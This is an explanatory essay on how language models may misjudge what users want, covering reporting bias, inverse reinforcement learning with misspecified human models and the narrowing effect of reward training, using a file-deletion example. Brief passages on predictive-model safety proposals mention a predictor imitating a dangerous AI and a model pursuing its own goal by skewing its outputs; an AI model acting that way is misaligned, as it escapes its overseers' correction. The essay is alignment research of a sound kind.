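When several solutions fit the training data, which one a model learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. When given prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and never occur in training, it still made the numbers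 of a's and b's match 43.7% of the time. Two other models, which had extra training on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a near-perfect fit does not guarantee the same abilities. They start from a distribution that supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For any ε above zero, and for prompts with enough examples, they construct another distribution that is within ε of the first in KL divergence but lacks this ability. Their small transformer did lean towards the sensible rule, and language models may also lean towards sensible beliefs about goals, but a low loss is not evidence that they do.

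### What people leave out

Suppose 1,000 people send the deletion request to an assistant that deletes everything, and 30 of them have intent B. If only one of those 30 says so, the record contains one message such as "I needed the finals" and 999 texts without one. A model that gives such a message a probability of 0.001 fits the text perfectly, so its text term is zero. If it also assigns intent A to everyone who sends no such message, it gives intent B a probability of 0.001, which is one-thirtieth of the true rate. The example model could have acquired its belief this way.

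Another model could assign a probability of 3% to a user having intent B, and one in thirty to a user with that intent saying so. It also predicts the message once in 1,000 requests, so its loss is the same. After a silent text, it correctly gives intent B a probability of 0.029. The model that assigns intent A to every silent text gives intent B a probability of zero, and its goal term is infinite because 29 of the 1,000 people have intent B but don't say so.

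The text determines only the product of the share of users with intent B and the share of those users who say so. A product of 0.001 would also fit a population in which half of all users have intent B and one in 500 of them mentions it.

Statements from people with intent A narrow the range only slightly. If 600 of the 1,000 users write something like "great, all gone", one complains and 399 are silent, the share with intent B could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%. Assuming that silent users resemble those who spoke gives an estimate of one in 601, or 0.17%, which is still 18 times too low.

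Checking the model's calibration over meanings would not reveal the error. If we sorted its predicted follow-ups into "delete everything" and "keep the finals", the frequency of each would match how often people write it.

### Reporting bias in real text

Reporting bias is people's tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with text and with language models' predictions. In Google Books, writers put a colour word before objects with one typical colour in 5.6% of mentions on average, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. The models' colour predictions correlated more strongly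 with the text than with the crowdworkers' answers.

Larger models do better on this test. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of the reporting bias found in neighbouring words. Presumably these models can draw on other passages that mention the usual colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also reports that models partly overcome the bias, but warns that how often people describe an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. A model could correct its belief about intent B in the same way if people with that intent described it elsewhere, for instance in forum posts about lost files.

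Scale helps less with things that writers rarely mention. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied image captions. People captioning a picture of a dog and a cat don't write "there are no parrots". They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a dataset scraped from the web, contain a genuine negation. They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, which varied in parameter count and amount of training data. Greater scale did not improve performance on spatial relations or on "before" and "after", and it barely helped with negation. Commercial models did better, though even OpenAI's o1 chose the correct negated caption only 64.7% of the time. These commercial models are from 2024 or earlier and their training data is secret, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

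Kamath and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to separate what people know from what they write. People captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% contained a statement about time. When the instructions explicitly asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. The writers could have included this information without being asked. Similarly, a user who assumes the finals are safe has little reason to write "don't delete the finals".

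The examples of photographs and bananas are only indirectly related to what users want. The closest evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 of these conversations, and it labelled 63% as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, 12% were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. In one common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, the model answers a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it.

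Part of this silence comes from the format, since in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and had no chance to object within the record. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The labels are also uncertain because, although Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, nobody asked the users what they had wanted. A model that labels a mismatch as silent has to guess the user's intent from text that does not state it, so its labels have the same identification problem as the beliefs they would help to check.

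### When corrections reveal the goal

One objection is that people do tell assistants when they get something wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn, and in 454 of 1,000 from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi annotated 109 conversations from the two collections message by message. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

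This is far more than one in thirty, so the deletion example is too pessimistic for long conversations. But if about 37% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn and about half of those contain feedback, only about 18% of all conversations contain any. The feedback also varies in how much it reveals. "I wanted the finals kept" identifies intent B, while "that's wrong" rules out only what the assistant did. Liu and colleagues found that praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some users praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful requests. They also found that using the content of complaints to improve a model's answers helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

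How often people give feedback matters less than who gives it. An analyst can work out from corrections how common each intent is if they know how likely people with each intent are to speak up. If one in thirty people with intent B complains, and nobody with intent A does, the analyst can multiply the complaints by thirty to estimate how many people have intent B. The analyst could learn that rate by asking a random sample of users directly. In a thousand interviews, they would find about 30 people with intent B, give or take five, provided people answer and know what they want.

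An analyst can also use several independent signals to find the share of users with intent B without interviews. Suppose people with intent B have a 20% chance of complaining in the chat and, independently, a 20% chance of mentioning the problem in a review, while people with intent A do neither. Then 0.6% of users complain, and 0.12% do both. A fifth of those who complain also write the review, so the analyst can infer that a fifth of the people with intent B give each signal. Dividing 0.6% by one fifth gives the correct share, 3%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

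Allman and colleagues give a more general condition, based on a theorem by the psychometrician Joseph Kruskal. If there are at least three signals, they are independent once the intent is known, and they can take enough different values for the number of possible intents, the data almost always determines how common each intent is and how often each signal accompanies it. The data does not show which intent is which, however, and the analyst must know the number of intents beforehand. The exceptions include cases where people with different intents behave identically. Having more equations than unknowns also does not guarantee a solution that is unique up to labels. With three hidden classes and four yes-or-no signals, there are 15 independent facts about the data and 14 unknown numbers, but the data still does not determine them.

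Independence is the condition most likely to fail for users, because people who complain in the chat may also be more likely to write reviews. Suppose a fifth of the people with intent B always do both and the rest never do either. Then 0.6% of all users complain, and all of them also write reviews. The earlier calculation would imply that everyone with intent B complains, and would give their share of users as 0.6%, a fifth of the true figure.

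Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found large differences of this kind in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. Among the users most fluent with AI, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least fluent, the figures were 24% and 12%. Visible failures therefore appeared in about 38% of the most fluent users' conversations and 3% of the least fluent users', a ratio of thirteen to one, compared with less than three to one for all failures. Training data drawn from such conversations would contain far more evidence of what fluent users object to than of what less fluent users object to. However, some of this difference follows from how fluency was defined, because a language model rated it from the same conversations, partly by whether users questioned or refined the answers.

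### Two proposals that build safety on prediction

Some safety researchers would rather use a language model as a predictor than train it to pursue goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest giving a model a context in which the most likely continuation is useful, such as the opening of a paper by capable human researchers. Their main concern is that the model might predict the output of a dangerous AI instead. They assume that the model accurately predicts what its "cameras" would record, where a camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. For a language model, that process includes people posting online and developers collecting and filtering the data.

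Accurate predictions of this kind are calibrated about observations. As Hubinger and colleagues explain, a developer can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief could have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a developer can condition on a user writing "thanks, perfect", but not on the user having got what they wanted. The developer has no way to ask the model about anything that never enters the training data.

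In one of their examples, a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it might infer that he wants to go home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with more information might infer that he left because of an earthquake. The inferred goal depends on both the observation and what else the model believes.

This problem is limited for the intended use, because the predicted research is itself the product. It becomes serious if someone uses the predictor to find out what a user wants. Reading the model's internal beliefs would not solve it, because that would recover q(g | x), which is 0.9 for model M and 0.1 for model N even though both predict the text perfectly.

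A related proposal builds a corrigible system, one that accepts correction and shutdown, around a predictor. It explicitly requires the predictor to be calibrated, because a model pursuing its own goal through its outputs would have to make some of them more likely than the evidence warrants, and a predictor with no systematic errors could not do this. Since training on human feedback can damage calibration, developers would instead label the training text for qualities such as niceness and correctness, and ask for those qualities when they use the model.

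This requirement concerns the model's goals, and M and N both satisfy it despite holding opposite beliefs about the user's goals. Labels that recorded whether users got what they wanted could help, but a rater who treats silence as approval would repeat the thirtyfold error. Corrigibility has a similar limit because the system can only accept corrections that people offer, and in the deletion example 29 of the 30 people with intent B never offer one.

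Both proposals could reduce the problem by widening what the model has to predict. Hubinger and colleagues mostly imagine cameras that are as extensive as possible, and note that developers can build new ones and add their output to the training data. For the deletion request, that could mean interviews with a random sample of users, or records of who later restored the finals from a backup. The loss would then score predictions about evidence of intent, as it did when people stated their intents. But inferring what people want from behaviour such as restoring a file still requires an assumption about how they act on their wants. If they may act irrationally in any way at all, even a complete record of what they do would not determine their goals.

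## How a wrong model of human behaviour yields wrong goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a well-studied way of inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function that explains them. Like any inference from behaviour to goals, this requires a model of how people's goals lead to their actions.

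A small error in the behaviour model can cause a large error about what the user wants. In the deletion example, one version of the assistant underestimated how often people with intent B write the bare words. The KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, averaged over everyone who tidies such a folder, is only 0.03 nats, yet that underestimate alone accounts for the thirtyfold mistake about intent B.

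Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational (also called Boltzmann-rational), which means that they choose better actions with higher probability:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, usually with later rewards counting for less. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses the best action. They act at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best action when it is very high.

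Suppose an assistant watches someone clear out report folders by hand. Let θ be how much more this person values keeping the finals than having an empty folder, and let β be 1. If θ is 0.41, a noisily rational person keeps the finals in 60% of folders. But this person presses "select all" out of habit half the time, which lowers the rate to 30%. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality infers a θ of −0.85 and concludes that the person would rather delete the finals. Watching more folders makes the assistant more certain of this wrong conclusion. The habit is worse than random choice because it always leads to deleting the finals. If the person had tossed a coin half the time instead, the estimate would have moved towards zero but kept the right sign.

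Real people have many such habits and biases. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard behaviour models. Those models are therefore misspecified, meaning their assumptions rule out how people actually behave.

### Behaviour alone does not separate goals from irrationality

The assistant could try to learn the habit from the data too, by inferring the goal and the behaviour model together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this fails without further assumptions. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows what the person does in every situation, every reward function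 still fits, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

Suppose someone deletes a whole folder and then spends an hour searching the backup for the finals. At least four accounts fit:

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| To keep the finals | Sensibly, with lapses |
| To do exactly what they did, including the search | Perfectly |
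| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores goals |
| To avoid everything they did | By always choosing the worst action |

Only the first explanation is plausible, but all four predict the same behaviour. An assistant that picked the wrong one could do great harm, since without more assumptions nobody can rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result holds even when the learner prefers simple explanations, a preference that usually makes such results disappear. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Any account that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three accounts in the table can each be built from the behaviour with a few short instructions, so they are close to this minimum.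 A plausible account has to describe both human values and human biases, which they argue takes a longer program.

They also argue that every plausible account of a person's behaviour has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and chooses the actions that least achieve it. A program that minimises a quantity need not be longer than one that maximises it.

These claims are partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the plausible account is the shortest. One can also object that if values and biases generate someone's behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. But even then, the plausible account would only be about as simple as the others, and this would not rule out the mirror image.

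A further objection is that the argument proves too much, since it would also show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions. This matters little in physics because, as the follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But an assistant has to act on what the person wants, and the four accounts imply different actions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do.

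Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planners that it cannot learn from observation. One example is that people who search a backup for an hour probably want the file. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share such assumptions.

### How much harm a small error can do

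In practice, designers start with a roughly right model of behaviour rather than considering every conceivable planner, and they want to know whether that model will give a roughly right goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

In both, a list of numbers θ describes the reward function. The learner chooses the θ under which its behaviour model makes the observed actions most likely. The error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

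Hong and colleagues give a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They state that for any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible human whose behaviour is within ε of the model in KL divergence, in every situation and for every θ, but for whom the reward error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance. This holds even though the observed actions are the ones this human is most likely to take.

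The figure of one half is slightly too strong, because if θ runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The construction does guarantee an error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance, so relying on the estimate is still unsafe.

In an example of the construction, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers if the parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees a single choice, say 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more attracted to a tiny interval around 0.99 than the learner assumes. The true θ is near 0, so the learner's error is almost as large as possible.

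If the interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk adds only about 0.01 nats of KL divergence, because the person would choose a number inside it about once in 1,700 tries. The trick depends on continuous actions, since an action from a short list cannot become a billion times more likely without greatly changing the overall distribution.

The example is adversarial because the quirk is exactly where the learner happened to look and appears only for the value of θ that makes the learner most wrong. The data are also unrepresentative. Although 0.99 lies in the interval where this person's probability density is highest, most of their choices would be far from it, and a few thousand ordinary choices would show that they prefer low numbers.

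**The encouraging result.** The second theorem assumes that behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if we plot the log probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Hong and colleagues then show that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence compares real and assumed behaviour at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters.

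With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let L(θ) be the assumed model's average log loss on the person's behaviour. As with any cross-entropy, L(θ) is the entropy of the behaviour plus a KL divergence. The learner picks the estimate θ̂ that minimises L, so for the true value θ*,

L(θ*) − L(θ̂) = KL at θ* − KL at θ̂ ≤ KL at θ*

Strong log-concavity makes L rise from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola:

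L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≥ (c/2) ‖θ* − θ̂‖²

Combining the two lines gives the bound. The published proof is longer and wrongly treats one term as a KL divergence, but the bound holds in this form. The shorter argument also needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which a designer can check.

In the folder example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, so that c is about 0.197. The habit of pressing "select all" half the time produces a KL divergence of 0.184 nats. The bound therefore allows a squared error of up to 1.87, and the actual error is 1.57, enough to reverse the inferred preference. If the habit took over only 5% of the time, the KL divergence would be 0.0019 nats, the squared error would be 0.015, and the assistant would correctly infer that the person prefers to keep the finals.

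Log-concavity rules out sudden jumps, such as the quirk around 0.99, and actions that become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues argue that most behaviour has no such reversals, since making chocolate more rewarding will not make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. They also give a natural exception, a small grid with two routes where going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

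The assumption also excludes behaviour that hardly depends on the goal. As the curve flattens, c approaches zero and the bound on the error grows without limit. When people with different intents word a request the same way, for example, the request is only weak evidence of what each of them wants.

### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small simulated worlds. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer square. The learner assumed that everyone was noisily rational with correct beliefs, and tried to infer how much the goal was worth.

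The KL divergence and the error in the inferred reward grew as the biases grew, with no sudden jumps. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's location. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would move the craft or had not finished learning to play.

In the test with real people, ten participants played a version of the game with only a few actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the games, trained a model to imitate how the participants played, and treated that model as the true human behaviour. They then changed the learner's model of human behaviour step by step, from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The learner inferred the position of the pad more accurately as its behaviour model improved.

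This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. It had only one unknown number, and the "human" was a single model fitted to ten people. The behaviour models were also blends of near-perfect play and the imitation, so they varied smoothly, whereas a designer's successive attempts may be wrong in quite different ways.

The guarantees are also much weaker than the measured results. Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in a person's beliefs about what their actions do. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and the grids' discount factor of 0.98, the constant is 75,000, so the bound is useless unless the beliefs are almost exactly right.

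Other limits matter more for an assistant. Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward parameters, and warn that a small error in these can lead to much worse actions in an unfamiliar environment. They also assume that anyone with the right behaviour model could identify the true θ from the data. The KL divergence in their bound compares real and assumed behaviour given the person's true goal, so nobody can calculate it without knowing that goal. Watching what people do is not enough to resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

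### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate ask which differences between real and assumed behaviour are harmless. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the data perfectly under its behaviour model. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best courses of action as the true one, while their stricter standard requires it to rank all courses of action in the same order.

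| Assumed behaviour | Harmless errors, weaker standard | Harmless errors, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any that leave the best action the most likely one | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The third model assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable at each step. The optimality model can't meet the stricter standard even when it is correct, because someone who always takes the best action reveals nothing about how they rank the other actions.

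The result for noisy rationality explains the folder example. The person prefers to keep the finals, and would do so 60% of the time without the habit. If the habit takes over in fewer than one folder in six, keeping the finals is still their most common action, and the assistant infers the right preference but the wrong strength. If the habit takes over more often, the assistant infers the opposite preference. Assuming noisy rationality therefore works despite many kinds of bias, as long as people usually do what is best for them. It fails when people regularly do something else, which might be when an assistant is most useful.

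None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose that clearing the folder is worth 1 to someone today and that missing the finals will be a loss of 1.5 next month. If they give next month half weight, they count that loss as only 0.75 and delete everything. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.98 will infer that the loss is below 1.02. At that weight, the true loss would outweigh the benefit of clearing the folder, but the learner takes the deletion as evidence that the finals were not worth much. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

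These conclusions are compatible with the smooth results in the experiments because Skalse and Abate require an exact match. They expect a slightly wrong discount rate to lead to similar, though not identical, best courses of action, and they leave the size of the difference to later work.

### Misjudging the options a person had

A learner can correctly model how people choose but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

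The same thing can happen with the reports. Suppose a person with intent B values removing only the drafts at 2 and deleting everything at 0, while a person with intent A values deleting everything at 2 and removing only the drafts at 0. Both value leaving everything at −1. The option to remove only the drafts is hidden in a menu, so both people choose between deleting everything and leaving everything. With β at 1, the person with intent B deletes everything 73% of the time and the person with intent A does so 95% of the time. The deletion is therefore weak evidence against intent B, and should lower its probability from 20% to 16%.

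Now suppose the assistant thinks the user could choose between deleting everything and removing only the drafts. It expects people with intent B to delete everything 12% of the time and people with intent A to do so 88% of the time. After seeing the deletion, it lowers the probability of intent B to 3.3%, because it wrongly believes the user turned down the option to remove only the drafts, which the user never saw.

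To find out which mistakes of this kind matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating routes through four grids containing lava, with the aim of avoiding the lava and finishing quickly. The robot correctly assumes that the person picks the best available route, but it may be wrong about which routes were available. The researchers classified its mistakes by whether the overall best route was available to the person and whether the robot's list of routes was too short, too long or partly different.

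In the worst class, the best route was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and each list contained routes that the other lacked. In one case, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the person seemed to have chosen the worst one. The robot inferred that the person wanted as much lava and as long a journey as possible, when the person actually wanted less lava and a shorter journey. Its reasoning was sound, but it falsely assumed that the person could have taken any route on its list.

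Freedman and colleagues measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. The average loss in this class was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus better ones, and about zero when the lists differed but both contained the best route. The median was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did, but a few caused very large losses.

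Some mistakes even help. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when the person would choose the same route from either of two lists and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. Each case where the confusion makes the robot do worse has a mirror case where it makes the robot do better by the same amount.

They suggest that it may be safer for a robot to assume too many options than too few, because this makes the worst class less likely. But in the peanuts example, the robot went wrong by including an option the shopper never noticed. The main experiment also used random lists, whereas a separate test used a more realistic bias. In that test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. This wrong assumption gave the robot a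 very inaccurate belief and a loss of 0.67.

### People who act on false beliefs

An action can also mislead because the person was wrong about what it would do. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the user who told a robot to climb a ladder had a sensible goal but a false belief about robots. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such false beliefs as a general explanation of poor decisions. They assume that people act almost optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works, and try to learn those beliefs.

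Their method has two stages. People first perform tasks whose goals the system already knows, and the system looks for the beliefs that would make their actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer goals on new tasks. The known goals supply information that, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, behaviour alone cannot. One known task is not enough, because the system could explain any action by supposing that the person believed every action led straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals.

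In a simulated grid, a standard method that assumed people's beliefs were correct failed to recover the goals of people whose beliefs were false. When Reddy and colleagues first estimated those beliefs and then gave them to the method, it recovered the goals accurately. A method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. Their actions best fit the beliefs of someone playing a slower game. The system used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to move next, then replaced the player's action with one that would actually take the craft there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "my actions were carried out", which refers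 to their literal commands, rose from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that was not statistically significant.

The improvement is indirect evidence that the system had learned the players' beliefs, because nobody could check those beliefs directly. The craft also moved 30% more slowly on average with assistance, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The method learned at most seven numbers about each game's physics, and a user's beliefs about an assistant, their files and their colleagues are much harder to summarise.

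### Does this apply to language models?

None of these experiments involved a language model, and no designer writes down a behaviour model for one. A language model learns from text how people with various goals write and act, so it need not assume that they are noisily rational. It can learn that people press "select all" out of habit, or that they often forget to mention the finals. This should remove some of the errors described above. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that learned behaviour models may be more accurate than hand-written ones, but think it unrealistic to hope for one without errors.

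The bound in Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem depends on how well a model predicts behaviour *given the person's goal*. Pretraining measures how well the model predicts text when the goal is unstated. As the "clean this up" example showed, a model can predict such text perfectly and still be badly wrong about how people with a particular goal behave. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that goal inference will improve as language models get better at predicting text.

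Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the behaviour model is learned from the same data as the goals. Reddy and colleagues instead learned the two in separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish these approaches and report that earlier attempts at separate learning met significant practical difficulties.

Language models have an advantage over a system that only watches people steer a spacecraft, because they learn from text in which people say what they want, explain why others act as they do, and call some of their own actions mistakes. From this text, a model can learn the shared judgments that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary. These statements are still behaviour, and someone who wanted the opposite of what people seem to want, and always chose the worst action for getting it, would write them too. The modest assumption that people are mostly sincere about what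 they want rules that person out. I therefore expect models to rarely get people's goals completely backwards where people discuss them openly, and to make errors more often where they do not.

Mistakes about users' options and false beliefs may be harder for a language model to avoid. Much of its training text is written by people to other people, who can be expected to ask before throwing away a final report. Someone writing to an assistant may not know that it can tell drafts from finals, or may wrongly assume that it will keep a copy. If the model interprets the request as though the user knew exactly what the assistant could do, it repeats the peanut mistake of treating the user's failure to ask for something as a decision not to have it.

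*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, proposes combining a learned predictor with inverse reinforcement learning. Developers would train a model to predict observations, locate its representation of one human operator, and extract its predictions of how that person would act in many situations. A second program would use these predictions to compute a probability distribution over the operator's goals. A search procedure would then choose actions that score well on those goals, so the plan works only if the distribution is accurate.

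The second program would favour goals that are simple and that the operator pursues well. It measures how well the operator pursues a goal by how rarely a random way of acting would do better. This rules out two of the implausible accounts in the table above. A person who always chose the worst action would score very badly, and if a person wants nothing, a random way of acting does just as well. But a person whose goal is to do exactly what they did gets a perfect score, so only the preference for simple goals counts against that account.

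The result therefore depends on how the program weighs simplicity against competence. Too much weight on competence would make it treat the operator's habits as things they want, while too much on simplicity would make it count some of their real but complicated wants as mistakes. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests finding the balance by testing on simpler agents whose goals are known, which assumes that the same balance is right for people. The proposal also lists two open problems: how to choose a simplicity measure and how to find the operator inside a neural network.

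## How assistant training changes the goals a model acts on

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies to requests. In reward training, it writes its own replies, and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies human raters prefer. Neither step is designed to make the replies match how often people have each intent.

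### A belief and a best answer

Wagner and Abend describe this as a shift from distribution estimation to response prediction. An estimator should match frequencies, while a predictor should return the single best reply. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin.

For the deletion request, the predictor is more useful. An assistant that deleted everything in 97% of cases and kept the finals in a random 3% would match p exactly but satisfy only 94.2% of users, because it would usually keep the finals for the wrong people. Always deleting everything would satisfy 97%.

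A predictor's replies reveal only which option it considers most likely, so they are poor evidence of its q. On this view, we should expect good predictors to show the overconfidence seen in instruction-tuned models, and Wagner and Abend call it a category error to read these models' output probabilities as confidence. But they don't show that the hidden belief is accurate.

### What reward training does to a rare intent

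A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the highest-scoring reply. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the β for noisy rationality). To find the best π, define

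π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π\*. This means reward training multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

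Suppose the starting model deletes everything in 97% of its replies and keeps the finals in 3%. Raters who cannot see the user's intent reward each reply by its chance of suiting the user, which is 0.97 for deleting everything and 0.03 for keeping the finals. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the two probabilities by 48.4 and 1.13 respectively, before rescaling. The odds in favour of deleting everything rise from 32 to 1 to about 1,390 to 1.

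| β | Share of replies that serve intent B |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.000003 |

Showing the raters each user's intent would not help, because the model still couldn't see it. Deleting everything would still average 0.97, with a score of 1 from 97% of users and 0 from the rest.

The same happens with smaller differences in reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that if every reply on one side earns at least Δ more than every reply on the other, training multiplies the odds of the higher-earning side by at least exp(Δ/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every reply the starting model could give above zero. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)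 traces the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

If the starting model had given intent B a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.03, the tuned share would be about 0.00002 instead of 0.0007. If a tester drew a thousand replies from each tuned model, there would be roughly an even chance that none of the two thousand replies served intent B, so the tester could easily miss the thirtyfold difference between the starting probabilities.

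### Loss of variety in real models

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

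| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reward training | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

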